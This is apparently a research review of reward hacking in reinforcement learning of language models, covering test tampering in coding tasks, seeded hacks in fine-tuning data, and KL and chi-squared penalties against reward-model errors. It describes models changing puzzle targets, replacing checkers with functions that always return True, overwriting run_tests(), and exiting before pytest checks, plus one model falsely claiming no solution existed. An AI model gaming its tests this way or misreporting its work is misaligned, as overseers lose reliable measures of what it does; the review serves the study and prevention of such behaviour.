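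The two sets of problems also had different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Neither set included problems that the policy had failed in all eight attempts. With no correct answers in the group, an accepted brace would often be the only answer rewarded, so problems far beyond a policy's ability may be the riskiest to train on.

### Can training go beyond what the model already does?

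If reinforcement learning only made existing behaviour more or less frequent, counting the exploits a model produces before training would cover every exploit that mattered. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current training on maths, code and visual reasoning comes close to this. They gave models k attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts at each problem solved about 9% more problems before training than after.

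Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes correct answers more frequent but produces few new ones. The original model also gave high probability to answers that the trained model wrote, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's answers extended the range of problems it could solve. Fine-tuning can likewise add a junk behaviour to a policy, which reinforcement learning then makes common.

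Whether the original model "already" has a behaviour depends on how many attempts count. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number, even random text would contain the right answer. Their comparisons mostly used up to about a thousand attempts. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the policy produced junk about once in 9,200 answers, and most exploits that rare would not show up in about a thousand attempts.

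Work from 2026 both supports and challenges this conclusion. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the models they were trained from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the word budget and getting solvable problems right more reliably. The trained models rarely solved a problem that the original had failed eight times.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of totals. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve others, so a falling total can hide real gains. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than the original did with sixteen. This is weaker evidence of new ability than it sounds, because the original models tested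 by Yue and colleagues often needed many more than sixteen attempts to catch up.

A count similar to exposure may explain the disagreement. In a simplified test world, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that training picked up a new action if enough groups of attempts were likely to contain a success with it. Below a threshold, training only strengthened existing tendencies. A bigger training budget, or continuing a run instead of restarting it, could push the count over the threshold. But the paper's formula failed to predict results for new model sizes, so the threshold has to be measured again for each set-up.

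A count taken before training can also go out of date. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on other problems raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds about a third of the time, even though nobody rewarded the full chain.

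The same could happen with an exploit. Writing a lone brace takes one step, and solving maths problems does not make a policy better at it. But an exploit in a coding task might require a model to find the test files, work out how they run and edit them without breaking anything, and ordinary coding practice improves all of those skills. A low count before training is therefore much better evidence that a policy won't learn to write braces than that it won't learn to tamper with its tests.

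## Coding models that could have tampered with their tests and learned the task

Some coding tasks let a model edit the test that decides its reward. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built such a task and trained eight publicly available language models on it. Six never learned to cheat and got better at the task instead.

The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine a few numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10 is a correct answer for the numbers 6, 10, 83 and 96 and the target 57. The puzzle comes as two short Python files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains the test function that checks it. The model has to return both files, and it earns the main reward only if the test passes.

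The model can easily cheat by changing the numbers or the target to suit an answer it already has, or by rewriting the checking function to accept anything. Khalifa and colleagues also computed a true reward by checking each answer against the original puzzle. They kept it out of training and used it to count hacks, meaning answers that passed the returned test without solving the puzzle. Unlike the detectors that Lyu and colleagues used, this comparison catches a wrong answer however the model got it accepted, but it misses a model that rewrites the test and also solves the puzzle.

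### Which models cheated

Each model trained with GRPO for five passes through at most 4,000 puzzles, writing eight answers per puzzle on each pass, for a total of up to 160,000 answers. The researchers then gave the six models that had not cheated another chance to cheat, by fine-tuning the original versions on data in which about 1.2% of the examples were hacks and running reinforcement learning again.

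The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. "Adapter" means the researchers froze the original parameters and trained a small set of added ones. A dash marks the two models that had already cheated.

| Model | What was trained | Reinforcement learning alone | After fine-tuning with 1.2% hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Whole model | Hacked about 60% of the time | – |
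| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Whole model | Learned the task | No sustained hacking |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Whole model | Learned the task | Under 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | Whole model | Learned the task | Under 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Adapter | Learned to hack | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Adapter | Learned the task | 80–90% at its peak |
| Qwen3-8B | Adapter | Learned the task | 80–90% at its peak |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adapter | Learned the task | Near zero |

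All of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's hacks changed the target, and about 7% also changed the input numbers, but none changed the checking function. On the puzzle with a target of 57, the model tried three sums, wrote that the puzzle might contain an error, and changed the target to 175, the result of its last attempt. Khalifa and colleagues describe the same route for models trained without fine-tuning as a group, but give no separate breakdown for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

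When a model's sum gives the wrong result, changing the target in the file to match is close to what the model might write anyway. Rewriting the checker takes a separate idea, so it probably appears less often in a model's early answers, though the researchers did not test this.

In both models that cheated, hacking rose sharply when progress on real puzzles levelled off. While a model is still improving, honest answers can earn the same reward as hacks, so each hack has a smaller advantage under GRPO, as on the easy maths problems.

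### What a few bad examples changed

The hacks in the fine-tuning data got there by accident. Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers before reinforcement learning, and Khalifa and colleagues did this with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They collected about 16,000 of its answers and kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test. But o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution. Filtering on the test alone could not remove those answers, and fewer than 200 of them stayed in the data.

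Right after fine-tuning, the six models still rarely cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate to 96% in the final evaluation. The model nearly always rewrote the checking function, one of the tricks o4-mini had used. On the same puzzle with a target of 57, it wrote that an exhaustive search had found no solution, although one exists. It also replaced the check with a line that always returns "True".

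The researchers also removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning with the resulting model. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and by the end the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than in any other condition. It could have earned the reward for the remaining 22% by editing one function. The seeded run had already shown that the model could make that edit and that training would reinforce it, so this is one of the clearest cases of an available exploit going unfound.

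Llama-3.1-8B is harder to explain, because it stayed near zero even after seeing the hacks. Khalifa and colleagues suggest its earlier training may be responsible, but did not test the idea.

A larger share of hacks in the training data might have changed the result. The researchers also fine-tuned three models with 3 billion parameters on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three shares, but more slowly when the share was lower. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B levelled off at about 40% and Qwen2.5-3B at about 19% when trained on 5% hacks, and both reached around half with the larger shares.

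Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% after training on nearly 200 hacks among 15,599 examples, but reached 80% after training on 100 among 2,000. The share of hacks therefore seems to matter more than their number. The larger set also contained about eight times as many honest solutions, which may have left the model with less need to cheat.

Honest examples may also have reduced hacking in Qwen2.5-3B. It hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but about 19% after fine-tuning on data that was 95% honest. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from a final evaluation and the second from a training curve. The Minecraft model that had mostly seen proper toolmaking showed a similar pattern.

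### A loophole that models found unaided

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied a test-overwriting loophole that models learned to exploit without any such fine-tuning. They used 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a coding practice site. The prompt names the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but does not show its code. If the model writes its own run_tests(), the environment runs that version and gives full reward if its tests pass. A correct solution earns the same reward.

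The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B on this task 195 times and Qwen3-4B 110 times, with various settings. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half the answers were hacks. Qwen3-4B was among the models that learned the task honestly in Countdown-Code, so its good behaviour there cannot be a fixed property of the model.

Training settings made a large difference to when hacking took over, even with the same starting model and the same loophole:

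- Generating more answers per problem could bring onset forward, as exposure would predict.
- Changing the order of the problems could delay it. Four orderings that the researchers designed and picked with the help of a simulator reached onset 97% later, on average, than four baseline orderings.
- Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ seems to have prevented onset altogether within the length of the runs.

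The last point is an inference from how the researchers scored their predictions. If a run never reached onset, they recorded the final step as its onset. For the lower learning rate, both the simulator and a forecast from real runs had an error of exactly zero, which is hard to explain unless none of the ten runs reached onset. Hacking may still have been spreading when the runs ended.

Repeated runs with identical settings also varied. Deng and colleagues used five real runs to predict the typical onset in five others with the same settings, and their predictions were off by 24% on average. Countdown-Code reports no repeats with different random seeds, so some of its six honest models might have cheated in another run.

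### Why the results differ

The LeetCode problems were probably harder to solve honestly, so fewer correct solutions would have competed with hacks. Deng and colleagues found that hacking took over relatively early when they put the easy problems first. They offer a similar explanation, that perhaps few correct solutions could compete with a hack when the hard problems were left together at the end.

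The two exploits also require different behaviour. In Countdown-Code, a model that copies the test back unchanged is honest by default. To exploit the LeetCode task, a model only has to write a function the prompt has already named. A coding model might well add a few tests to its answer without trying to cheat, and if those tests were too weak to catch a mistake, training would still reward it for writing them.

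Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Deng and colleagues included working solutions if the model had also written a test weaker than the real one. Khalifa and colleagues would have counted these solutions as honest.

The learning rate may also have mattered. Khalifa and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate at which the LeetCode runs seem to have missed the exploit. The comparison is loose for Qwen3-4B, because Khalifa and colleagues trained the whole model while Deng and colleagues trained an adapter, and adapters usually need a higher rate. At the same low rate, hacking still took hold within about 100 steps in some of the fine-tuned models. The low rate may have slowed the spread of a rare hack, but it did not stop training from reinforcing one that the model already produced. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so their relative importance is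 unknown.

### Frequency, difficulty and knowledge

Deng and colleagues found that the rate of hacking before training did not reliably predict when hacking would take over, since a model with a higher starting rate could take longer to reach that point. They also studied a second loophole, in which programs could earn full reward by passing just the examples printed in the prompt. Among early answers that passed only those examples, ordinary wrong programs were much more common than programs that listed the expected outputs, but the programs that listed outputs were the ones that spread.

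This counts somewhat against exposure as a predictor, since both kinds of answer earned rewards and training favored the rarer one. That is perhaps partly because listing the outputs works on almost any problem, while a mistake that happens to pass one set of examples is unlikely to help with the next.

An exploit can also be harder to carry out. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems that came with the correct answer. The easiest version stated the answer plainly, while the other three required the model to work it out in one, two or three steps, so that 12 might appear as 3 × 3 + 3. With the plain answer, the model earned nearly full reward within a few training steps. Each added step slowed it down, but it ended up near full reward in all four versions.

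In these runs, difficulty delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. However, the answer was always in the prompt and the model only had to learn to use it, while test tampering may require the model to come up with the trick itself.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on hard contest problems. They ran the tests with pytest, a common Python testing tool. A submission could fool the tests in several ways, such as exiting the program with a success signal before any answer was checked. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the models on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that described these tricks. In separate runs, they described the tricks in the prompt instead.

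They took this design from a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude models by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They adopted it because a coding model may already have read about testing tools in its earlier training, and the documents imitate that exposure.

All four models learned to cheat after reading the documents, even though the documents described the tricks as misaligned and the prompt did not mention them. They included Llama-3.1-8B, the model that had resisted the hacks in Countdown-Code. When the prompt did mention the tricks, an instruction not to use them delayed and reduced cheating but did not stop it.

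For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained two of the models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning but without the documents. These models rarely passed even the leaky tests. They could seldom solve the problems, so cheating was almost the only way they could pass, and one line of code would have been enough. Training still did not make them good at cheating, presumably because they hardly ever tried it.

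The documents may not have added knowledge in the ordinary sense. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could identify the tricks as reward hacks in a multiple-choice quiz. But the quiz described each trick, and recognizing a trick is easier than thinking of it while working on something else.

### Were the models too small, or the runs too short?

Although all of these models are small, their size does not explain very well why some of them missed exploits. A model with 0.6 billion parameters learned to overwrite its tests in the LeetCode task, while models with 12 and 14 billion missed the pytest tricks when nobody supplied them. Without fine-tuning, the two models that cheated in Countdown-Code had 3 and 7 billion parameters, and models of similar size, both smaller and larger, did not cheat.

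After fine-tuning on data with 1.2% hacks, the larger Countdown-Code models cheated more, except for Llama-3.1-8B. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. But they trained every model with 7 or 8 billion parameters through an adapter and updated all the weights of the smaller ones, so the training method could account for some of the difference. Llama-3.2-3B also reached a cheating rate of 80% once the share of hacks was high enough, so a small model was capable of the exploit.

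Two other papers studied somewhat larger models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions scored by a weak grader. During training, the share of newly credited points that stronger graders rejected grew at a similar rate in both models and in the smaller model from the main experiments. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, on coding tasks with loopholes. Prior training meant to give the model a good character did not prevent reward hacking. However, the model already hacked often on a different set of tasks before this training, so the result is weak evidence about whether training can lead a model to discover an exploit from scratch.

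The objection is stronger for the most capable models. Khalifa and colleagues cite earlier work in which OpenAI's o3-mini, with access to its code and the tests, learned to rewrite grading scripts. The fact that six small models missed an exploit is poor evidence that a model able to reason about how to bypass a test would miss it too.

The training runs were long enough for two off-the-shelf models to start cheating, and others started within about 100 steps after being fine-tuned on a few hacks. But the two that cheated without this fine-tuning did so when their progress on honest puzzles stalled. The other six were still learning the task, and might also have stalled and started cheating in a longer run.

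## How KL penalties and pretraining hold a policy back from reward-model errors

A test suite or a yes-or-no judge can only accept or reject an answer, but training a chatbot to write helpful replies usually requires finer distinctions. Developers therefore train a second model to predict which replies people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Some of those predictions are wrong, and a policy can learn to exploit the errors. The standard defence is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. The penalty can keep a rare exploit rare, but a modest change in its strength can remove the protection, and many developers of reasoning models now train without it.

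### A learned reward and a charge for moving away

Training from human preferences usually goes like this:

1. Developers pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers. The result is the starting policy, π₀.
2. The starting policy writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people pick the better answer in each pair.
3. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving every answer a number, r.
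4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to write answers with a high r.

A reward model is usually trained on the assumption that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(a)−r(b))), where r is the reward. If the rewards are equal, the predicted probability is 50%, and if a's reward is higher by 4, it is 98%. Because the model was trained on text that the starting policy wrote, it may be badly wrong about very different text.

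The penalty therefore discourages unusual text. Instead of the reward alone, training maximizes

E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where E[r] is the average reward of the policy π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

with the sum running over all possible answers y. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that π₀ considered unlikely. If a policy starts to give a one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, it has moved by about 0.08 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

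Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the training code applies the KL penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end of the answer.

### What the penalty permits

It is possible to work out exactly which policy maximizes this objective. Define a new policy

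π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so an answer with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

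*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the same result to compare two outputs. The ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the starting ratio multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β).

Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million and gets a reward 4 higher than ordinary answers, which all score the same. The table shows how common the exploit is at the optimum.

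| β | Factor exp(4/β) | Share of answers that are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 2,981 | 0.3% |
| 0.4 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.3 | 617,000 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 8.9 million | 90% |
| 0.2 | 485 million | 99.8% |

At β = 0.5, three in a thousand answers used the exploit, but halving β to 0.25 would make it the normal answer. A developer who saw only the low rate at 0.5 might wrongly think there was room to relax the penalty a little.

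The exploit reaches half of all answers when β equals the reward gap divided by log(1/starting probability), which is 0.29 here. Developers choose β, but they don't know the reward gap of an exploit that nobody has found. A gap of 8 at β = 0.5 is as bad as a gap of 4 at β = 0.25. Rarity offers limited protection, since an exploit with the same reward gap that starts at one in a billion still reaches half of all answers at β = 0.19. Exploits can also add up. A thousand exploits that each have a starting probability of one in a million and a reward gap of 4 would together make up 75% of answers at β = 0.5, although each looks harmless alone.

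With pass-or-fail rewards, an exploit may have no lead over a correct answer. *SAGE* (2026) notes that the penalty preserves the relative probabilities of answers that earn the same reward. Take a problem that the starting policy solves once in eight attempts, with an exploit at one in a million that also passes. At the optimum, the wrong answers fade and the exploit remains 125,000 times rarer than a correct solution. If the policy can never solve the problem, the exploit is the only thing that passes. At β = 0.04, which *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* gives as a common value in reasoning work, exploits would then outnumber failures by 72,000 to one. (GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so its exact figures would differ.)

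### What a finite run reaches

The optimum is where training would end with unlimited sampling and a network that could set each answer's probability separately, but real runs have neither. A run of 300 steps with 256 answers each has about a 7% chance of producing a one-in-a-million exploit even once. At β = 0.25, the optimum is 90% exploits, yet most such runs would finish without producing any. A run without exploits is therefore poor evidence that the penalty was strong enough.

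Pretraining and fine-tuning provide this second kind of protection by determining what the policy tries. This protection works without a KL penalty, as the unseeded runs of Lyu and colleagues showed, and it also matters when the penalty is strong. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* repeated its tests with β = 1 (25 times the common value). Of the three counts it compared, the number of groups that contained a success still best predicted what training would pick up.

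A real network also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one problem affects others. In experiments with plain gradient descent in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a policy that shared parameters across prompts went from 5% hacks to 100%, and its accuracy fell from 93% to zero. A policy with separate parameters for each prompt never hacked more than its base model. A calculation that treats each problem separately can therefore be too optimistic, because an exploit learned on hard problems may spread to easy ones.

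Some developers also periodically replace the reference policy in the penalty with the current policy, as in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025). This prevents sudden jumps but lets the policy move any distance from where it started over time. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), the optimum after i such rounds is the same as after one round with a penalty of β/i. Two rounds at β = 0.5 would therefore raise the exploit in the table from 0.3% to 90%.

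Ackermann and colleagues' experiments went better than this would suggest. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and had a stronger reward model compare the results with reference summaries. A model with 1 billion parameters won 62% of comparisons when the KL penalty's reference policy stayed fixed and 78% when it was periodically reset. No weaker penalty with a fixed reference policy matched the 78%. They think the resets lead training towards policies for which the reward model is more accurate.

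### What the penalty changed in practice

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before a learned reward stops being useful. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

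The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − γ log d), with d = √KL(π‖π₀),

where α and γ are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1). Larger proxy models had a smaller γ, so the policy could move further before its answers got worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

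Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given distance from the initial policy, but the gold score at that distance did not measurably change. The penalty only made the gold score settle earlier, so they compared its effect to early stopping. In their set-up, the penalty could keep the policy close enough to its starting point for the reward to remain reliable. They warned that the penalty's effect might be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm also implicitly penalised moving away from recent versions of the policy.

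A KL divergence that is safe for one search method may not be safe for another. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n−1)/n, so even picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a divergence of only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy for the same improvement or damage.

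Gao and colleagues also found that a larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable policy automatically finds more errors, but the comparison covered only two sizes of an old model. Gao and colleagues thought that more capable systems might one day manipulate the proxy deliberately, in which case larger policies could exploit it more.

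Later studies differ on how much the penalty helps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning first. It compared no KL penalty with penalty coefficients (β) of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge's evaluations showed similar reward hacking in every case.

Ackermann and colleagues got a different result when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They scored its answers with either a language-model judge of the same size, which could see the correct answer, or a rule-based check. They also tested gradient regularization, which steers training away from parameter values where a small change would sharply alter the reward. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

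| Training | Rewarded by a language-model judge | Rewarded by a rule-based check |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The policy trained with the judge improved with the KL penalty and collapsed without it, while the penalty made almost no difference with the rule-based check. The results were less favourable for a smaller model with 0.5 billion parameters, where the penalty raised accuracy from 21% to 24% with the judge but lowered it from 52% to 44% with the rule-based check.

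The type of exploit may explain part of the disagreement. Without regularization, the models that Ackermann and colleagues trained wrote many brackets and made-up HTML tags. The starting policy would rarely produce these, so the KL penalty on them is large. An exploit that looks like an ordinary answer, such as flattery or excessive length, moves the policy much less from its starting point. Neither paper tests this explanation.

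*Wrong the Same Way* reports a case where the KL penalty did harm. Training had reduced the share of hacks by about 10 percentage points compared with the base model. A penalty of β = 0.3 eliminated that improvement and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. The penalty preserves the base model's mix of honest and dishonest answers among those that pass, so it helps only if training would have made that mix worse.

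### When extreme errors are too common

The optimum exists only if Z is finite. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed what can go wrong when Z is infinite. They wrote the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the reward model's error, and asked how often the starting policy produces answers with an extremely large X.

Reward-model errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the starting policy has a 1/t³ chance of writing an answer whose reward exceeds t. Moving 1% of the policy's probability to answers with rewards above 1,000 raises the average reward by about 10 or more and adds about 0.15 nats to the KL divergence from the starting policy. Moving only 0.001% to answers with rewards above 1,000,000 raises the average by at least as much, but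 adds only about 0.0003 nats. By moving less probability to answers with higher rewards, the policy can make its KL divergence arbitrarily small without reducing the gain in average reward.

With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^−t, both moves would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, because the rarity of the extreme answers cancels the advantage of using fewer of them.

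Kwa and colleagues proved the general version. If the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. If true value is not heavy-tailed and the KL limit is small, that policy has nearly the same average true value as the starting policy, so the extra reward comes from error. A larger β doesn't remove the problem, because the KL divergence needed to reach the target can be made arbitrarily small. If true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes average true value grow without bound.

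The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. In the example, the starting policy writes an answer above 1,000 once in a billion attempts, so an ordinary training run would probably never produce one. Kwa and colleagues also say that their low-KL policies are only one of many families that score well, and that training would more likely raise both the reward and the KL divergence.

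The researchers looked for heavy-tailed rewards in two open reward models and mostly found light-tailed ones. When Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scored 16,000 answers from a chat model, the rewards were roughly normally distributed. They also ran an automated search for token strings that Starling scored highly. Using the best string in 1% of answers would shift the chat model by about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average reward by only about 0.02. They could not search every possible string, and these are small models from several years ago.

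A reward model can fail under strong optimization even if its errors are light-tailed. Gao and colleagues had seen the gold score fall, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value, and they give an example of how this could cause failure. True value follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right about answers more than one standard deviation from the average. For answers closer to the average, its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. Although the errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest rewards go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting hard for reward produces answers of average quality.

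Capping the reward also prevents the catastrophic case, and pass-or-fail scores are already capped. But a cap can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a disastrous loss beyond the cap. A cap also doesn't rule out exploits that reliably earn a full score, since they don't need a heavy tail.

### A steeper charge for rare behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* proposes replacing KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence. Both use the ratio of the new policy's probability for an answer to the starting policy's. χ² divergence is the average of this ratio over the new policy's answers, minus 1. KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm over the same answers, so it grows much more slowly when the new policy moves to answers that are very rare under the starting policy.

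The proposal comes with a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy, and measure a policy's gain on each reward in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)).

A developer who makes the bracket positive knows the true reward has improved, even if they can't optimize that reward directly. The guarantee applies only to policies that stick to behaviour the starting policy sometimes shows.

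The one-in-a-million exploit shows how much stricter the χ² penalty is than the KL penalty. Raising the exploit's share to 1% of answers adds 0.04 to the average reward. At β = 0.25, the KL penalty for this change is about 0.02, so the change still increases the penalized reward. The square root of the χ² divergence is about 10. With a correlation of 0.9 and rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the χ² penalty is therefore about 4.4, roughly a hundred times the gain.

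*Correlated Proxies* also changes the penalty to compare occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there. Usual KL penalties compare the actions two policies would take in the same situation, but small differences in action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the starting policy took similar actions, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

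The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
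| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model with a learned reward | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every unpenalized policy was worse than the one it started from. The usual KL penalty prevented most of the damage, but in pandemic policy and glucose control it did not really improve on the starting policy. The occupancy version did better on all four tasks that involve a sequence of situations. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, actions and occupancy are equivalent, so the last row compares only χ² with KL, and the difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

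The best penalty strength is also easier to find in an experiment than in practice. The researchers could measure the true reward and pick the strength that maximized it. A developer who has only a proxy would have to estimate its correlation with the true reward, and an overestimate would make the penalty too weak.

### Training without the penalty

*Learn from the Gap* (2026), from September 2026, says that many recent projects leave out the KL penalty. The change began at least 18 months earlier. *Learn from the Gap* puts it down to clipping, a limit on the size of each update, but other developers have given other reasons:

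- *DAPO* (2025) argued that a model can move far from its start while it learns long chains of reasoning, so the restriction is unnecessary. It also used a rule-based check instead of a reward model, to avoid reward hacking.
- *Magistral* (2025) found that the policy moved a long way even with the penalty, and that keeping a second copy of the model for comparison was not worth the computing cost.
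- *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because both copies would not fit in memory.
- *Olmo 3* (2025) called its removal "a common practice" and reported that it did not lead to over-optimization.

Some agents are also trained without the KL penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools, sets β to zero, and *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) leaves the penalty out. Other projects keep it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies its strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for maths. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of the Kimi models kept it for stability. None of these papers counts how many projects train without the penalty, and developers of closed models publish few such details. The evidence is enough to call the practice common for reasoning tasks with checkable answers,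 but not to estimate a percentage.

On such tasks, the penalty often makes little difference to accuracy. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports average accuracy of 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it across five sets of maths problems. In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images learned faster without the penalty but later got worse, while the penalized model kept improving. *CARE-RFT* (2026) criticizes the penalty for growing without limit as an answer's starting probability approaches zero, which can block new ways of reasoning. The penalty depends only on how unlikely an answer was at the start, so it is the same for a new proof and an equally rare exploit.

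Removing the penalty can also make training unstable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without it when rewards were sparse. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a β of 0.0001 prevented a collapse. A penalty that weak would barely restrain an exploit at the optimum, since a reward lead of 1 would multiply the exploit's odds by e^10,000. It probably helped by steadying the updates. The same paper also reports reward hacking in which the model left its reasoning section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model sometimes earned it by adding more empty tags.

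### What still holds a policy back

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without the KL penalty, the objective doesn't refer to the starting model. All policies that always get full marks are then equally good under the objective, whether they solve the problems or fool the judge. Which of them training reaches depends on the starting model and how training changes it.

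The starting policy still determines which exploits can earn reward early in training, and those exploits compete with honest answers that earn the same reward. In *Wrong the Same Way*, this competition reduced hacking below its starting level in some conditions.

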